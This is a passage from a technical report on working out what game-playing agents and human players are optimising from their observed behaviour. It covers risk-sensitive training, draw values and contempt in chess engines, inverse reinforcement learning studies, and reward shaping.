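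The workaround was to let Stockfish choose among the winning moves. When the transformer gave all of its top five moves a winning chance above 99%, and Stockfish confirmed this, the program played whichever of the five Stockfish ranked highest. The program handled repetition separately because the network had no record of earlier positions. If a move would produce the same position for the third time, which allows a draw, the program set that move's winning chance to 50%. Someone who studied the finishing moves of the repaired program would therefore learn about Stockfish's objective, not the transformer's.

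Leela and the transformer both play aimlessly in won positions, which reveals that their training targets left out how quickly a win comes. Leela's target recorded the result of a game but not its length. For the transformer, Stockfish supplied the number of moves to mate, but the conversion to percentages discarded it. An observer could not tell from the moves alone whether the builders had never included this information or had discarded it.

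## Aggressive and cautious play from different attitudes to risk

A program may attack because it has learned to prefer risk, treats a draw as nearly worthless, predicts that its opponent will blunder, or has correctly calculated that the attack will succeed. Any of these can lead to the same move, so calling a program aggressive doesn't explain why it plays that way. Two simulated sports are a good place to start because the researchers set the agents' attitude to risk themselves.

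### Training agents to like or avoid risk

In *Learning Diverse Risk Preferences in Population-based Self-play*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) modified PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected. Ordinary PPO gives good and bad surprises equal weight, so the agent learns to maximise its average reward. The modified version sets their relative weight with a number τ between 0 and 1. This τ is unrelated to the winning-chance curve τ(x) in SAI.

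The agent keeps an estimate V of the reward still to come from each situation. The surprise at each step is

δ = reward + γ × V(next situation) − V(current situation)

where γ is slightly below 1 and discounts later rewards. V(current situation) then changes by

2α × average of [τ × δ if δ is positive, (1 − τ) × δ if δ is negative]

The step size α is 1 / (2 × max(τ, 1 − τ)), which makes the larger of the two weights equal to 1. At τ = 0.5, the update is the ordinary one. At τ = 0.9, a good surprise counts nine times as much as a bad one of the same size, and at τ = 0.1, a bad surprise counts nine times as much as a good one. Jiang and colleagues prove that V approaches the value of the best possible case as τ approaches 1, and the value of the worst possible case as τ approaches 0.

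A gamble that pays +1 or −1 with equal probability has an average payoff of zero, but V settles at 2τ − 1, where the weighted surprises cancel. An agent with τ = 0.9 values the gamble at 0.8 and would choose it over a guaranteed 0, while an agent with τ = 0.1 values it at −0.8 and would refuse it.

Jiang and colleagues first tried the method on a 4×4 grid with a flag worth +1, water that takes away a point per step, and a wind that pushes the agent in a random direction half the time. Agents with τ from 0.2 to 0.4 took the longest path, well away from the water. Agents from 0.5 to 0.7 took a middle path, and those at 0.8 and 0.9 took the shortest, along the water's edge. The agent at 0.1 was so cautious that it did not always reach the flag.

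In the volleyball game, an agent gains a point when the ball lands on the opponent's side and loses one when it lands on its own. Agents with τ of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 each played against the 0.5 agent. Agents with higher τ stood farther from the fence and hit the ball at a lower angle, on average over 200 rollouts (recorded runs). The risk-seeking agent positioned itself to spike the ball, while the risk-averse one concentrated on catching it.

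In the sumo game, two four-legged "ants" try to knock each other over or out of the ring. An agent with τ = 0.3 spread its legs, lowered its body and held on to the floor, while its opponent, with τ = 0.7, kept attacking. This contrast comes from watching typical matches, not from measurements like those for volleyball.

### Could an observer recover τ?

An observer who knew that the three volleyball agents differed only in τ could rank them by τ. To estimate the values, the observer would need reference agents trained in the same way with known values of τ. Even then, nearby values might be hard to tell apart, since the agents at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 all took the middle path in the grid. An observer might also mistake the agent at 0.1 for an incompetent one.

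The two volleyball measurements are weaker evidence than they seem. Jiang and colleagues explain that the game's physics lets an agent hit the ball low only from far behind the fence, so the angle and the distance largely reflect the same choice. The 200 rollouts also cover only one agent at each level of τ. They show how consistently each agent plays, but two agents trained separately with the same τ might also stand at different distances.

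An observer who doesn't know the training method faces a harder problem, because a liking for risk and a low opinion of the opponent can produce the same choices. If a gamble can end only in a win or a loss, an agent with a given τ values it exactly as a risk-neutral agent would if it believed the odds of winning were τ / (1 − τ) times higher. At τ = 0.9, it values an even chance of winning as a risk-neutral agent would value a 90% chance. Much of the uncertainty in these games is about what the opponent will do, so a risk-neutral agent could believe its odds are higher because it underestimates its opponent.

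The value of a draw is another explanation. In sumo, a win is worth 2,000 points, a loss −2,000, and a draw −1,000 to each player. Suppose defending always leads to a draw and attacking always leads to a win or a loss, and ignore the smaller rewards that guide training.

| Agent | Attacks if its chance of winning exceeds | Draw value that would give a risk-neutral agent the same threshold |
|---|---|---|
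| τ = 0.3 | 44% | −250 |
| τ = 0.5 | 25% | −1,000 |
| τ = 0.7 | 12.5% | −1,500 |

An observer who did not know the rewards could therefore mistake the defensive ant for a risk-neutral agent that hardly minds a draw.

Win rates would not reveal τ either. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that two policies can win equally often on average and still differ greatly in their worst cases.

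Jiang and colleagues also trained populations of five agents with different values of τ. An agent whose rating fell too far behind copied a better agent, including its τ, and then shifted τ by up to 0.2. The best resulting agent won 64% of its volleyball games and 67% of its sumo matches against agents from ordinary self-play. Because this process kept the attitudes to risk that went with higher ratings, a taste for risk in these agents was partly a means of winning.

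### AlphaZero's sacrifices

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, had no setting for risk. It learned chess from the wins, losses and draws of games against itself (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018, *AlphaZero*), yet its play quickly gained a reputation for attack. Crowder (2018), a tournament player, called it "surprisingly aggressive". In the review *Game changer*, Keene (2019) compared it to former world champion Garry Kasparov: "aggressive, sacrificial, seeking the initiative while keeping its own king safe". Kasparov was pleased to find its style dynamic, "much like my own".

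*Game Changer* (2019), the book Keene reviewed, is by Sadler and Regan, two strong players who had worked with DeepMind. It has a chapter on sacrifices "for time, space and damage", in which AlphaZero gives up material for a lasting positional advantage. Silver and colleagues also report that AlphaZero sacrifices material early for gains that come much later.

Despite these sacrifices, AlphaZero lost only 6 of its 1,000 games against Stockfish, winning 155 and drawing 839. A much stronger player can make some unsound gambles without losing, so the score doesn't prove that every sacrifice was correct, but a reckless player would probably have lost more games.

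A sacrifice looks risky to someone who counts pieces, because the loss is definite and the compensation uncertain. AlphaZero's value network has no built-in piece values. If giving up a pawn raises the expected result from 0.10 to 0.15, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1, AlphaZero's calculation treats the move as a gain and subtracts nothing for the lost pawn. Its reward places a draw halfway between a win and a loss, so a certain draw should have the same value as an even chance of winning or losing.

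Sadler and Regan believe that estimating probabilities lets AlphaZero head for positions that are promising in general, without a concrete line that proves it. Thore Graepel of DeepMind told them that averaging makes AlphaZero's search robust to errors in evaluating any one position. Both ideas are plausible, but Sadler and Regan checked their ideas about AlphaZero's style against its games with Stockfish. The two engines differed in evaluation, search and hardware, so those games can't isolate the cause of AlphaZero's style.

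### What a draw is worth

Suppose a quiet move wins 10% of the time and draws the other 90%. A sharp move wins 40%, draws 25% and loses 35%. With a win worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw d, the average values are

quiet: 0.10 + 0.90d

sharp: 0.40 − 0.35 + 0.25d = 0.05 + 0.25d

The two moves are equally good when 0.65d = −0.05, or d = −1/13, about −0.08. The quiet move is better above that value, and the sharp move is better below it.

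| Value of a draw | Quiet move | Sharp move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary chess) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| −0.08 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| −0.33 (three points for a win, one for a draw) | −0.20 | −0.03 |
| −1 (a draw counts as a loss) | −0.80 | −0.20 |

For a chess player that maximizes the average value of its final results, attitude to risk depends only on d, the value it gives a draw. Chess has three possible results, so once a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, d is the only number left to choose. Go with a half-point komi has no draws, so a player that cares only about the result has no attitude to risk of this kind.

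Leela Chess Zero can change the value it gives a draw (d) without retraining, because its network estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss separately. Leela Chess Zero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) gives a sample output of 39.5% for a win, 32.4% for a draw and 28.1% for a loss. The developers added a draw setting in March 2020, partly for Armageddon games, in which a draw counts as a win for Black. But Leela Chess Zero's *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (2023) reports that the setting had little effect on which openings the program chose.

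The worked example makes that result seem more surprising than it is. Changing d matters only when the moves differ in how often they lead to a draw. White rarely wins from the starting position when strong engines play each other, so if every sensible opening draws about equally often, lowering d reduces their values by about the same amount. An observer could therefore see ordinary openings from an engine for which a draw is as bad as a loss.

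### Contempt for the opponent

An engine's *contempt* setting makes it play as if its opponent were weaker. In the version Leela Chess Zero introduced in 2023, the user enters a playing strength and a rating difference, and the program uses these to adjust its estimated chances of a win, draw and loss, but not the value of each result. In the example, turning 2.5 of the 35 expected losses per hundred games into wins would raise the sharp move's expected value to 0.10, equal to the quiet move's if the quiet move's chances didn't change.

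The choice is about equally sensitive to each cause:

| What changes, with the rest fixed | Point at which the choice flips |
|---|---|
| Value of a draw | falls from 0 to −0.08 |
| Weight on good surprises (τ) | rises from 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Expected results of the sharp move | 2.5 losses per hundred become wins |

The last row also shows how skill can be mistaken for a taste for risk. A player strong enough to save those games would be right to play the sharp move against an equal opponent, but a spectator whose estimate was off by 2.5 games in a hundred would call it a gamble.

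Matthew Sadler used contempt in a video series about "Crazy Leela", whose openings included wild attacks. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) explains that he set the players' ratings at 2700 and 2300, with the effect at half strength. In a corrected version, these settings were roughly equivalent to 2300 against 1950 at full strength, which was probably much more contempt than he intended. The developers had warned that strengthening the effect increases aggressiveness "gradually towards overplay".

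Contempt doesn't weaken the program's own search, which still finds tactics beyond the level the user entered. It also leaves the policy network's suggestions unchanged, so the developers recommend searching at least 10,000 positions for Leela to depart from its usual moves. In a very fast game, an observer might see no effect from the setting.

### Playing without a queen

Contempt matters most when the program starts with fewer pieces, because it can then win only if its opponent makes mistakes. If Leela started without its queen and assumed perfect replies, it would rate nearly every move as losing, much as KataGo did when it gave Shin Jin-seo two stones.

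Contempt alone was not enough. Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that ordinary networks with contempt played much worse as the handicap grew, especially without a bishop. The developers then trained specialised networks. Marcogio9's *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (2024) describes training on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that emulated strong human play. The new network beat grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to 2, with 2 draws.

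*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) later changed only the search. The search examines the opponent's replies normally until it has visited a position a set number of times. It then freezes the proportions in which it has tried each reply and keeps sampling from them, even if some replies turn out to be blunders. The program therefore models an opponent who looks only a little way ahead, while still searching deeply for its own moves. A lower visit limit makes the modeled opponent weaker.

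Joshi compared the two searches without a queen, against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins, ordinary search | Wins, search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23.4% | 36.8% |
| 800 | 35.3% | 57.8% |
| 20,000 | 25.4% | 81.7% |

With ordinary search, searching further eventually made Leela's results worse, because it found better replies for the opponent and began to play as it would against a top engine. With search-contempt, Leela used the extra search to exploit the opponent's mistakes.

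The style changed as well. In ordinary chess, Joshi had the same network play 100 games against itself at each of several limits. With a limit too high to take effect, both sides usually exchanged pieces and drew. With a limit of five visits, decisive games were at least as common as draws, and almost every game had sacrifices, trapped pieces or attacks on the king. In one level position, the ordinary search preferred a quiet rook move, while search-contempt advanced a pawn into a position that the network had initially rated as even but was worth −0.82, close to lost. The network and the values of the results had not changed, so the imagined opponent accounts for the difference.

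Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes similar choices in games against people. Leela avoids exchanges even when this worsens its position, and it aims for pawn structures that few humans know. An opponent of its own strength would probably exploit these choices.

The approach has worked well against humans. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Leela beat Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players of fast chess, by 14 to 2 without a knight and by 9.5 to 4.5 without a rook. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela played 31 slow games without a rook against club players and masters in November 2025, winning 18, drawing 8 and losing 5. Every human who won had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish. In *queen for knight* games, where Leela gives up its queen and the opponent a knight,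 the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong beat it by 20 to 14 in early 2026. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that no other player in the challenge achieved an equal score or better at the same time limit.

Leela also readily accepts draws. Its settings assume an opponent good enough to score 50% despite the handicap. If the opening goes well for the human, Leela's expected result falls below a draw, and it often lets the human draw by repeating moves. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge noticed this too. An observer might call Leela aggressive for avoiding exchanges or cautious for accepting early draws, but both habits follow from the same estimate of its chances.

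### Telling the causes apart

Some of these causes predict different behaviour in well-chosen positions:

| Cause of attacking play | Does a much stronger engine approve of the attacks? | Does the player accept a draw in a very bad position? | Does it gamble more on known odds, such as wind or dice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain strength | Yes | Yes | No |
| Low value for a draw | Often not | Less readily, or never if a draw equals a loss | Only to avoid a draw |
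| Weak imagined opponent | Often not | Usually | No |
| Extra weight on good surprises | Often not | Less readily | Yes |

Strength is the easiest explanation to check. DeepMind has released 210 of AlphaZero's chess games against Stockfish, and anyone can examine the sacrifices with a newer engine, with contempt turned off and draws scored as zero. If the engine also chooses them, good play is enough to explain them. The pawn advance in Joshi's example would fail this check, as would many of the attacks in which Leela Zero Score overreached.

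An agent's response to draw offers helps show whether it places a low value on draws or assumes a weak opponent. Leela will repeat moves when behind, which is good evidence that its odds play doesn't come from a low draw value. Strong contempt could also make a program play on, because it can lead the program to evaluate its position as still better than its opponent's. The most useful test positions are therefore so bad for the program that even a weak opponent should win them.

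A researcher could add chance events that the opponent doesn't control, such as random pushes with known probabilities in sumo, to test whether an agent favours risk or just expects a weak opponent. An ant that attacks because it expects a clumsy opponent has no reason to gamble on the pushes, whereas one trained with a high τ should gamble on both the pushes and the opponent. The agent must have practised with the pushes, since otherwise its response might only reflect unfamiliarity.

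A taste for risk and a low draw value are the hardest pair to tell apart. They are equivalent for a player that averages over results, but an agent trained with τ can behave differently from such a player. Suppose one agent has τ = 0.7 and counts a draw as 0, while another averages and counts a draw as −0.4. Both would give up a certain draw for a 35% chance of winning and a 65% chance of losing. Now suppose both options are preceded by an 80% chance of winning outright, so that the original choice matters only in the other 20% of cases. The averaging player still gambles, because it values the gamble at 0.74 and the safe option at 0.72. If the uncertainty resolves in a single step, the agent with τ = 0.7 switches to the safe option, which it values at 0.90, compared with 0.88 for the gamble. A researcher could build that choice into a simple game with known odds. In chess, the difference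 of 0.02 would probably be smaller than the error in any estimate of the winning chances.

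## Working back from recorded play to a reward

Many of the tests described so far, such as changing the komi, need control over the agent, but an observer often has only a record of past play. Inverse reinforcement learning searches for a reward that would explain such a record. Researchers have applied it to simulated soldiers, players of an online game and American football coaches. Unlike observers of AlphaGo and KataGo, they did not have a published objective to check the answer against in any of these cases.

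### Features, weights and a search

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) posed the problem as extracting a reward from observed, optimal behaviour. The observer begins by choosing *features*, which are measurable properties of a situation, such as a Go player's winning chance or whether a car has just hit another. The method then assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features:

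reward(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

The observer knows the features φ and wants to find the weights w. The choice of features limits what the search can find. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a driver's true reward may be "personal happiness", which is hard to write as a function of the traffic.

For each way of playing, one can add up each feature over a game, counting later moments slightly less, and average the totals over many games. Multiplying these averages by the weights gives the reward that this way of playing earns. Abbeel and Ng search for weights as follows:

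1. Start with any way of playing and compute its feature averages.
2. Find the weights under which the recorded player earns more than every computed player so far, by the widest possible margin.
3. Use ordinary reinforcement learning to compute the best play for those weights, and add it to the collection.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the margin is tiny.

If the true reward is a weighted sum of the chosen features, at least one computed player earns nearly as much of it as the recorded player does when the search ends. Abbeel and Ng prove that the search ends after a limited number of rounds, but they also say it can produce a good imitation without recovering the true reward.

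### The maximum-entropy version

A reward of zero everywhere makes all play optimal, so it "explains" any record. Real players also make mistakes, and sometimes no reward makes the recorded play clearly better than every alternative. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with both problems by treating behaviour as random but tilted towards reward. If ζ is a path, meaning a whole sequence of situations and actions, and f(ζ) is its list of feature totals, then

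P(ζ | w) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w)

Here Z(w) is the sum of exp(w · f) over all possible paths, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path with one more unit of reward is about 2.7 times as likely. Of the many distributions that match the recorded feature averages, this one has the highest entropy, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes as "being as random as possible otherwise".

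The observer picks the weights that make the recorded paths most probable, by maximising

L(w) = Σ log P(ζᵢ | w)

The slope of L with respect to each weight is proportional to the matching feature's average in the record minus its average under the current weights. If the recorded player collects more points than expected under the current weights, the next step raises the weight on points. The fit stops when the averages match.

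Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. On trips not used for fitting, the predicted route covered 78.8% of the distance the driver drove, compared with 72.4% for a model that picked the fastest route.

The formula resembles the Boltzmann rule for single moves, but the two can assign different probabilities to sequences of moves. Suppose a road forks, with one branch leading straight to the destination and the other forking again into two routes, and all three routes earn the same reward. The single-move rule, applied at each fork, gives the direct route 50% and the other two 25% each. The path formula gives routes with equal reward equal probability, so each gets a third.

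In a game, an opponent's reply can change the rest of the game, a complication that taxi routes mostly lack. Ziebart and colleagues handle uncertain outcomes with an approximation that assumes the uncertainty has little effect on behaviour, which is doubtful for a Go player facing an attack.

### A fit by hand

We can do a small fit with the two invented Go positions from the start of the report. In the first, move A leads to a win 4 percentage points more often than move B, but its average margin is 10.5 points smaller. In the second, the player can keep a point or give it up and wins either way. Suppose a player meets ten positions of each kind, chooses A eight times, and keeps the point six times.

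Let w be the weight on each percentage point of winning chance and m the weight on each point of the score. With only one choice per path, the log of the odds between two moves equals their difference in reward. The fit therefore matches the record when

4w − 10.5m = ln(8/2) = 1.39

m = ln(6/4) = 0.41

The solution is w = 1.41. One point on the board is then worth 0.29 percentage points of winning chance to this player, less than half of what it is worth to KataGo. Small changes in the record have large effects on the answer:

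| Times the player keeps the point | Weight on winning chance (w) | Weight on points (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 of 10 | −0.72 | −0.41 |

If the player had kept the point one fewer time, it would look like a pure win-maximiser. If it had kept the point two fewer times, the fit would imply that it prefers losing and picks A only because it dislikes B's larger margin. Ruling out negative weights would turn that second result back into a pure win-maximiser, but collecting more data is a better remedy. It takes roughly 100 positions of the second kind to distinguish a player who keeps the point 60% of the time from one who keeps it half the time. The fit also assumes that a point matters as much in a quiet endgame as in a choice between two very different lines, and more data would not correct that assumption.

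### Three strategies in a combat game

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Strategy Identification*, Rucker, Adams and colleagues (2021) simulated 36 matches between a red and a blue force on open ground. Red always attacked head-on. The researchers steered blue towards an assault in 12 matches, a flanking attack in 13 and a retreat in 11, while the game's AI controlled the individual soldiers. They recorded each soldier's position and health every three seconds.

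Their six features were the shortest and longest distances to living soldiers on each side, and two measures of the angles between the forces. They used a variant of Abbeel and Ng's search, which has to compute the best play for every trial reward. To do that, they built a simple simulator in which one blue soldier could move freely through a recorded match. All the other soldiers repeated their recorded movements, so no enemy would chase the blue soldier if he ran.

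The researchers then grouped the 36 recovered rewards by similarity, without using the strategy labels. One group contained nine of the 11 retreats, and another contained 20 of the 25 assaults and flanking attacks. The third contained the remaining seven matches. In all seven, the forces had started very close together, and soldiers often died before the AI could follow any strategy. In the other 29 matches, the rewards separated all the retreats from the attacks, but did not separate assaults from flanking attacks. Grouping the matches by raw behaviour showed little pattern.

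A classifier trained on the labels gave a less clear result. It identified the strategy in 72% of matches (26) from the rewards and 61% (22) from the raw behaviour. Even if the reward classifier correctly identified every match that the other did, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. Rucker and colleagues also chose part of their method by looking at which version seemed to give the best rewards, which could have favoured the rewards in the comparison.

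The labels are ground truth about strategy because the researchers chose the strategies, but the researchers had no true reward to compare with the recovered one. The paper treats winning as the goal of both forces and a strategy as a plan for winning. A recovered reward for keeping away from the enemy therefore describes how blue retreated, but blue may have retreated in order to win.

Rucker and colleagues argue that a reward is more useful than a description of behaviour because it can predict what a player will do when conditions change. They used a recovered reward to control one soldier in a recorded match, and the soldier's path followed the original until near the end. But this was the same match on the same ground, so it did not test whether the reward could predict behaviour under changed conditions.

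### Recognising a player without knowing the aim

Telling a retreat from an assault is closer to recognising a style than to inferring an objective. Programs can recognise chess players' styles extremely well without trying to infer their objectives. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and Sen (2022) use the term *behavioural stylometry* for identifying someone from their decisions alone. Given 100 labelled games, their program picked the right player from thousands of candidates 98% of the time. Presumably nearly all of those players were trying to win, so differences in their objectives can't explain much of that success.

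*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020) describes personal models for 400 players, which the researchers also used to identify who had played a set of games. Given every move of 100 games, they named the right player 98.3% of the time. Given ten games and only the moves after each side's fifteenth, they were right 11% of the time, compared with 0.25% expected from guessing. Some of the drop comes from having fewer games, but the missing openings probably matter too, and a favourite opening may be only a habit.

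The same researchers found personal patterns in blunders, which they defined as moves that cut the player's winning chance by more than 10%. Because hardly anyone blunders on purpose, mistakes can help identify the player while revealing little about what they want.

*Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2025) defines play style more broadly, as a projection of an agent's beliefs, values and intentions. Lin's measure sorts game situations into discrete states so that it can compare what players do in similar situations. One test of the measure is whether it can identify 200 Go players. If beliefs and values both shape style, as Lin argues, then two players with different styles may want different things or merely expect different things, and the measured distance between their styles does not distinguish these cases.

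SAI shows that changing the objective can also change the style of play, since the same network collected far more points at some settings than at others. A classifier trained on labelled games from two settings could probably identify which setting a new game came from. But it would return only the label, and someone would already have to know which label meant "plays for points".

### What players want from World of Warcraft

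In *Beyond Winning and Losing*, Wang, Sun and Zheng (2018) tried to infer directly what players wanted. They studied World of Warcraft, an online game in which people develop characters, fight monsters and join groups called guilds. Their data covered more than 70,000 users over three years and recorded each user's zone every ten minutes. They tried to explain where a player chose to go next.

The researchers took five motives from earlier research on online games and turned each into a feature:

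| Motive | How they measured it | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| Advancement | Speed of levelling up, relative to the average | 0.40 |
| Relationship | Time in the current guild | 0.21 |
| Teamwork | Recent visits to zones with team activities | 0.16 |
| Escapism | Length of the session and run of daily logins | 0.12 |
| Competition | Visits to zones where players fight each other | 0.10 |

For each motive, the researchers trained a neural network on the logs to predict how much of that feature a player could expect in the long run after moving to a given zone. They then found the non-negative weights that minimized the total amount by which the players' actual choices scored below the best available ones. This method allows for mistakes, but each one adds to the total being minimized.

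The logs don't record what players wanted, so Wang and colleagues couldn't check the inferred motives directly. They relied on prediction and on agreement with earlier studies. Their model predicted the next zone 56.5% of the time, compared with 45.9% for a model that rewarded only advancement and 31.0% for a classifier that copied past choices. Some players had over a hundred zones to choose from, so this is good evidence that people don't move around the game only to level up as fast as possible.

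It is much weaker evidence for the particular weights. Wang and colleagues treat the weights as shares of a player's motivation, with advancement making up 40% for the average player, but the shares depend on the units. If they had counted competitive visits in pairs, the same preferences would need twice the weight on competition, and its share would rise from 10% to about 18%. The features also overlap, because a visit to a battleground counts as both competition and teamwork. They also report that guild members value relationships more than other players do, but they measure relationships by time spent in a guild, which partly guarantees that result.

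In November 2008 an expansion raised the maximum level from 70 to 80, and the fitted weight on advancement rose sharply. Wang and colleagues describe this as an increase in motivation, but a level 70 player whose wants never changed would also have started levelling again, because the expansion added ten levels to gain. A reward that was separate from the environment should stay the same in such a case. The weight may have risen because the networks, trained on logs from both periods, did not fully account for the new opportunity.

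The researchers acknowledge that they can't easily tell intention from poor play. Some players spend hundreds of hours on solo quests without levelling up quickly, either because they enjoy the quests or because they don't know a faster way. If the researchers had surveyed a few hundred of the same players about their motives, they could have compared the answers with each player's fitted weights.

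### Football coaches on fourth down

In American football a team has four attempts, called downs, to advance ten yards. On the fourth, the coach can punt, which gives the ball to the opponent but usually far down the field, or try to kick a field goal for three points. The coach can also "go for it" and try to gain the remaining yards. If that fails, the opponent takes over in a better position than after a punt. Analysts using statistical models have long recommended that coaches in the National Football League go for it more often.

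Sandholtz, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, asked what attitude to risk would make the coaches' choices optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning normally infers the reward, assuming that the player maximises its average. This study instead fixed the reward as points and inferred which quantile the coaches maximise. The τ-quantile of an option is the value that its result falls at or below with probability τ, so a coach with a low τ judges each option by one of its worse outcomes. This τ is different from the weight used to train the volleyball agents, though a low value means caution in both.

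In an invented example, going for it succeeds 55% of the time, and success is worth 3 points, counting expected scoring later in the game. Failure is worth −1.5 and a punt is worth 0. Going for it averages almost 1 point, so a coach who maximises the average should do it. A coach with τ = 0.3 compares −1.5 with 0 and punts, while a coach with τ = 0.6 compares 3 with 0 and goes for it.

The researchers used play-by-play data from the 2014 to 2022 seasons to estimate how each option turns out at each field position and distance. For each half of the field, they then chose the τ whose predictions matched the most actual decisions. Often a range of values fitted equally well. For example, a coach who always punts could have any τ low enough to make punting best everywhere, so the study limited its estimates to between 0.2 and 0.8.

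By this measure, coaches were generally cautious, more willing to take risks in the opponent's half than in their own, and bolder in later seasons. For comparison, Sandholtz and colleagues fitted τ to the recommendations of the 4th Down Bot, a statistical model that maximises the chance of winning. The coaches' τ was lower than the bot's in nearly every situation. The main exception was when a team in the opponent's half had less than a 5% chance of winning; the two values were then about equal.

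The bot also provides partial ground truth, because its objective is known and is the same all over the field. An accurate method should therefore find the same risk tolerance everywhere, but the fitted τ was higher in the opponent's half, as it was for coaches. This surprised the researchers, who suspect bias in the data and the complexity of the bot's own model. Some of the coaches' apparent risk tolerance in the opponent's half may therefore come from the method. The finding that coaches are more cautious than the bot is more reliable, since the same method was applied to both.

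### Caution, blame or different odds

A low τ is only one way to describe a coach who punts too often. Sandholtz and colleagues say that a coach's true objective may mix winning, points, social conformity, past experience and other things. Keeping one's job could be among them. Fans and owners may blame a coach for a failed gamble but not for a conventional punt, even if the gamble was the better choice. Or the coach may want only points and underestimate the chance of success. In the invented case, each of these explains the punt:

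| Explanation | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Dislike of risk | τ of 0.45 or less |
| Fear of blame | A failed attempt costs the coach the equivalent of more than 2.2 points |
| Mistaken belief | The coach thinks the attempt works less than a third of the time, when it really works 55% of the time |

The analysts could also be the ones with the mistaken belief. Teams that are good at short gains go for it more often, so the recorded success rate is too high for a typical team. Sandholtz and colleagues cite work by Daly-Grafstein showing that this bias makes the recommended policies too aggressive. They also cite Lopez's finding that the data record both two inches and 71 inches to go as one yard. Coaches can see the difference and go for it more often when the distance is very short, which makes "one yard" look easier than it is. Sandholtz and colleagues added third-down plays to the data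 to reduce the first bias, but a coach may still know things about the team that league-wide averages miss.

The pattern of decisions doesn't show which of the three explanations is right. Coaches take more risks late in games they are losing, as all three predict. When a punt almost guarantees defeat, even a pessimist should go for it, and failing would bring the coach little extra blame. The rise in risk-taking over the seasons is just as ambiguous, because coaches may have learned better odds from analysts, or owners may have become more forgiving of failed attempts.

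Information from outside the play-by-play record would help more. Before a season, researchers could ask coaches how often they expect to succeed in various fourth-down situations, then compare the coaches' answers with their teams' results. If the estimates were accurate and the coaches still punted, mistaken belief would be a poor explanation for the punts. To separate fear of blame from dislike of risk, researchers could compare a coach's decisions before and after a long contract extension. The extension should make blame less harmful to the coach, but there is no obvious reason it would change the coach's dislike of risk.

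## Why different rewards can produce the same play

Extra information might reveal why football coaches punt too often. But some rewards make the same moves best in every position, so no amount of watching would reveal which one a player follows.

### Constants and rescaling

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterised the whole set of rewards under which a given way of playing is optimal. In the standard setting, where play never ends, that set always includes a constant reward, because every choice then earns the same total. Multiplying a reward by a positive number also leaves the optimal play unchanged, so an agent that gets 10 for a win and −10 for a loss should play exactly like one that gets 1 and −1. An observer can't work out the scale from the player's mistakes without knowing β, the reliability of the player's choices in the Boltzmann rule, because a reward ten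 times as large with a β one tenth as large gives every move the same probability.

Adding a constant to the reward for every move is more likely to change an agent's play in games that can end early. For example, a chess program that gets 1 for a win plus 0.01 for each move can get more reward in a won position by delaying mate, so the constant has changed its objective.

### A bonus that cancels itself

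Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that a much larger family of changes leaves optimal play alone. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives each position a number and equals 0 once the game is over. Then replace the reward R for taking action a in position s and arriving at s′ with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount on later rewards. Programmers use this method, potential-based shaping, to encourage a learner on the way to a distant goal.

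The proof adds up the extra terms over a game that passes through positions s₀, s₁, …, s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. The last potential is zero because the game is over, which leaves −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting position, so the player can't change it. It shifts the value of every option from s₀ by the same amount, so their order stays the same.

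Suppose a player can either end a game at once or capture a piece first and then end it. Let γ be 0.9, and let the potentials of the three states be 3 at the start, 10 after the capture and 0 at the end.

| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to end | 1 | 1 + 0 − 3 = −2 |
| Start to capture | 0 | 0 + 9 − 3 = 6 |
| Capture to end | 2 | 2 + 0 − 10 = −8 |
| **Total, ending at once** | 1 | −2 |
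| **Total, capturing first** | 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 | 6 − 0.9 × 8 = −1.2 |

Capturing first is better by 0.8 under both rewards. The shaped rewards include 6 points for the capture, but the player loses those points at the end, so they don't show that the builders wanted captures.

The same arithmetic applies to playing for points in Go. Suppose two programs each get 1 or −1 for the result and also, without discounting, the change in their lead after every move. The first keeps those points at the end, so its total includes the final margin, and it should play for points as well as for the win. The second gets the same rewards until the game ends, when the last step subtracts its final lead from its reward. The extra reward is then pure shaping, and the second program should be as indifferent to its margin as AlphaGo.

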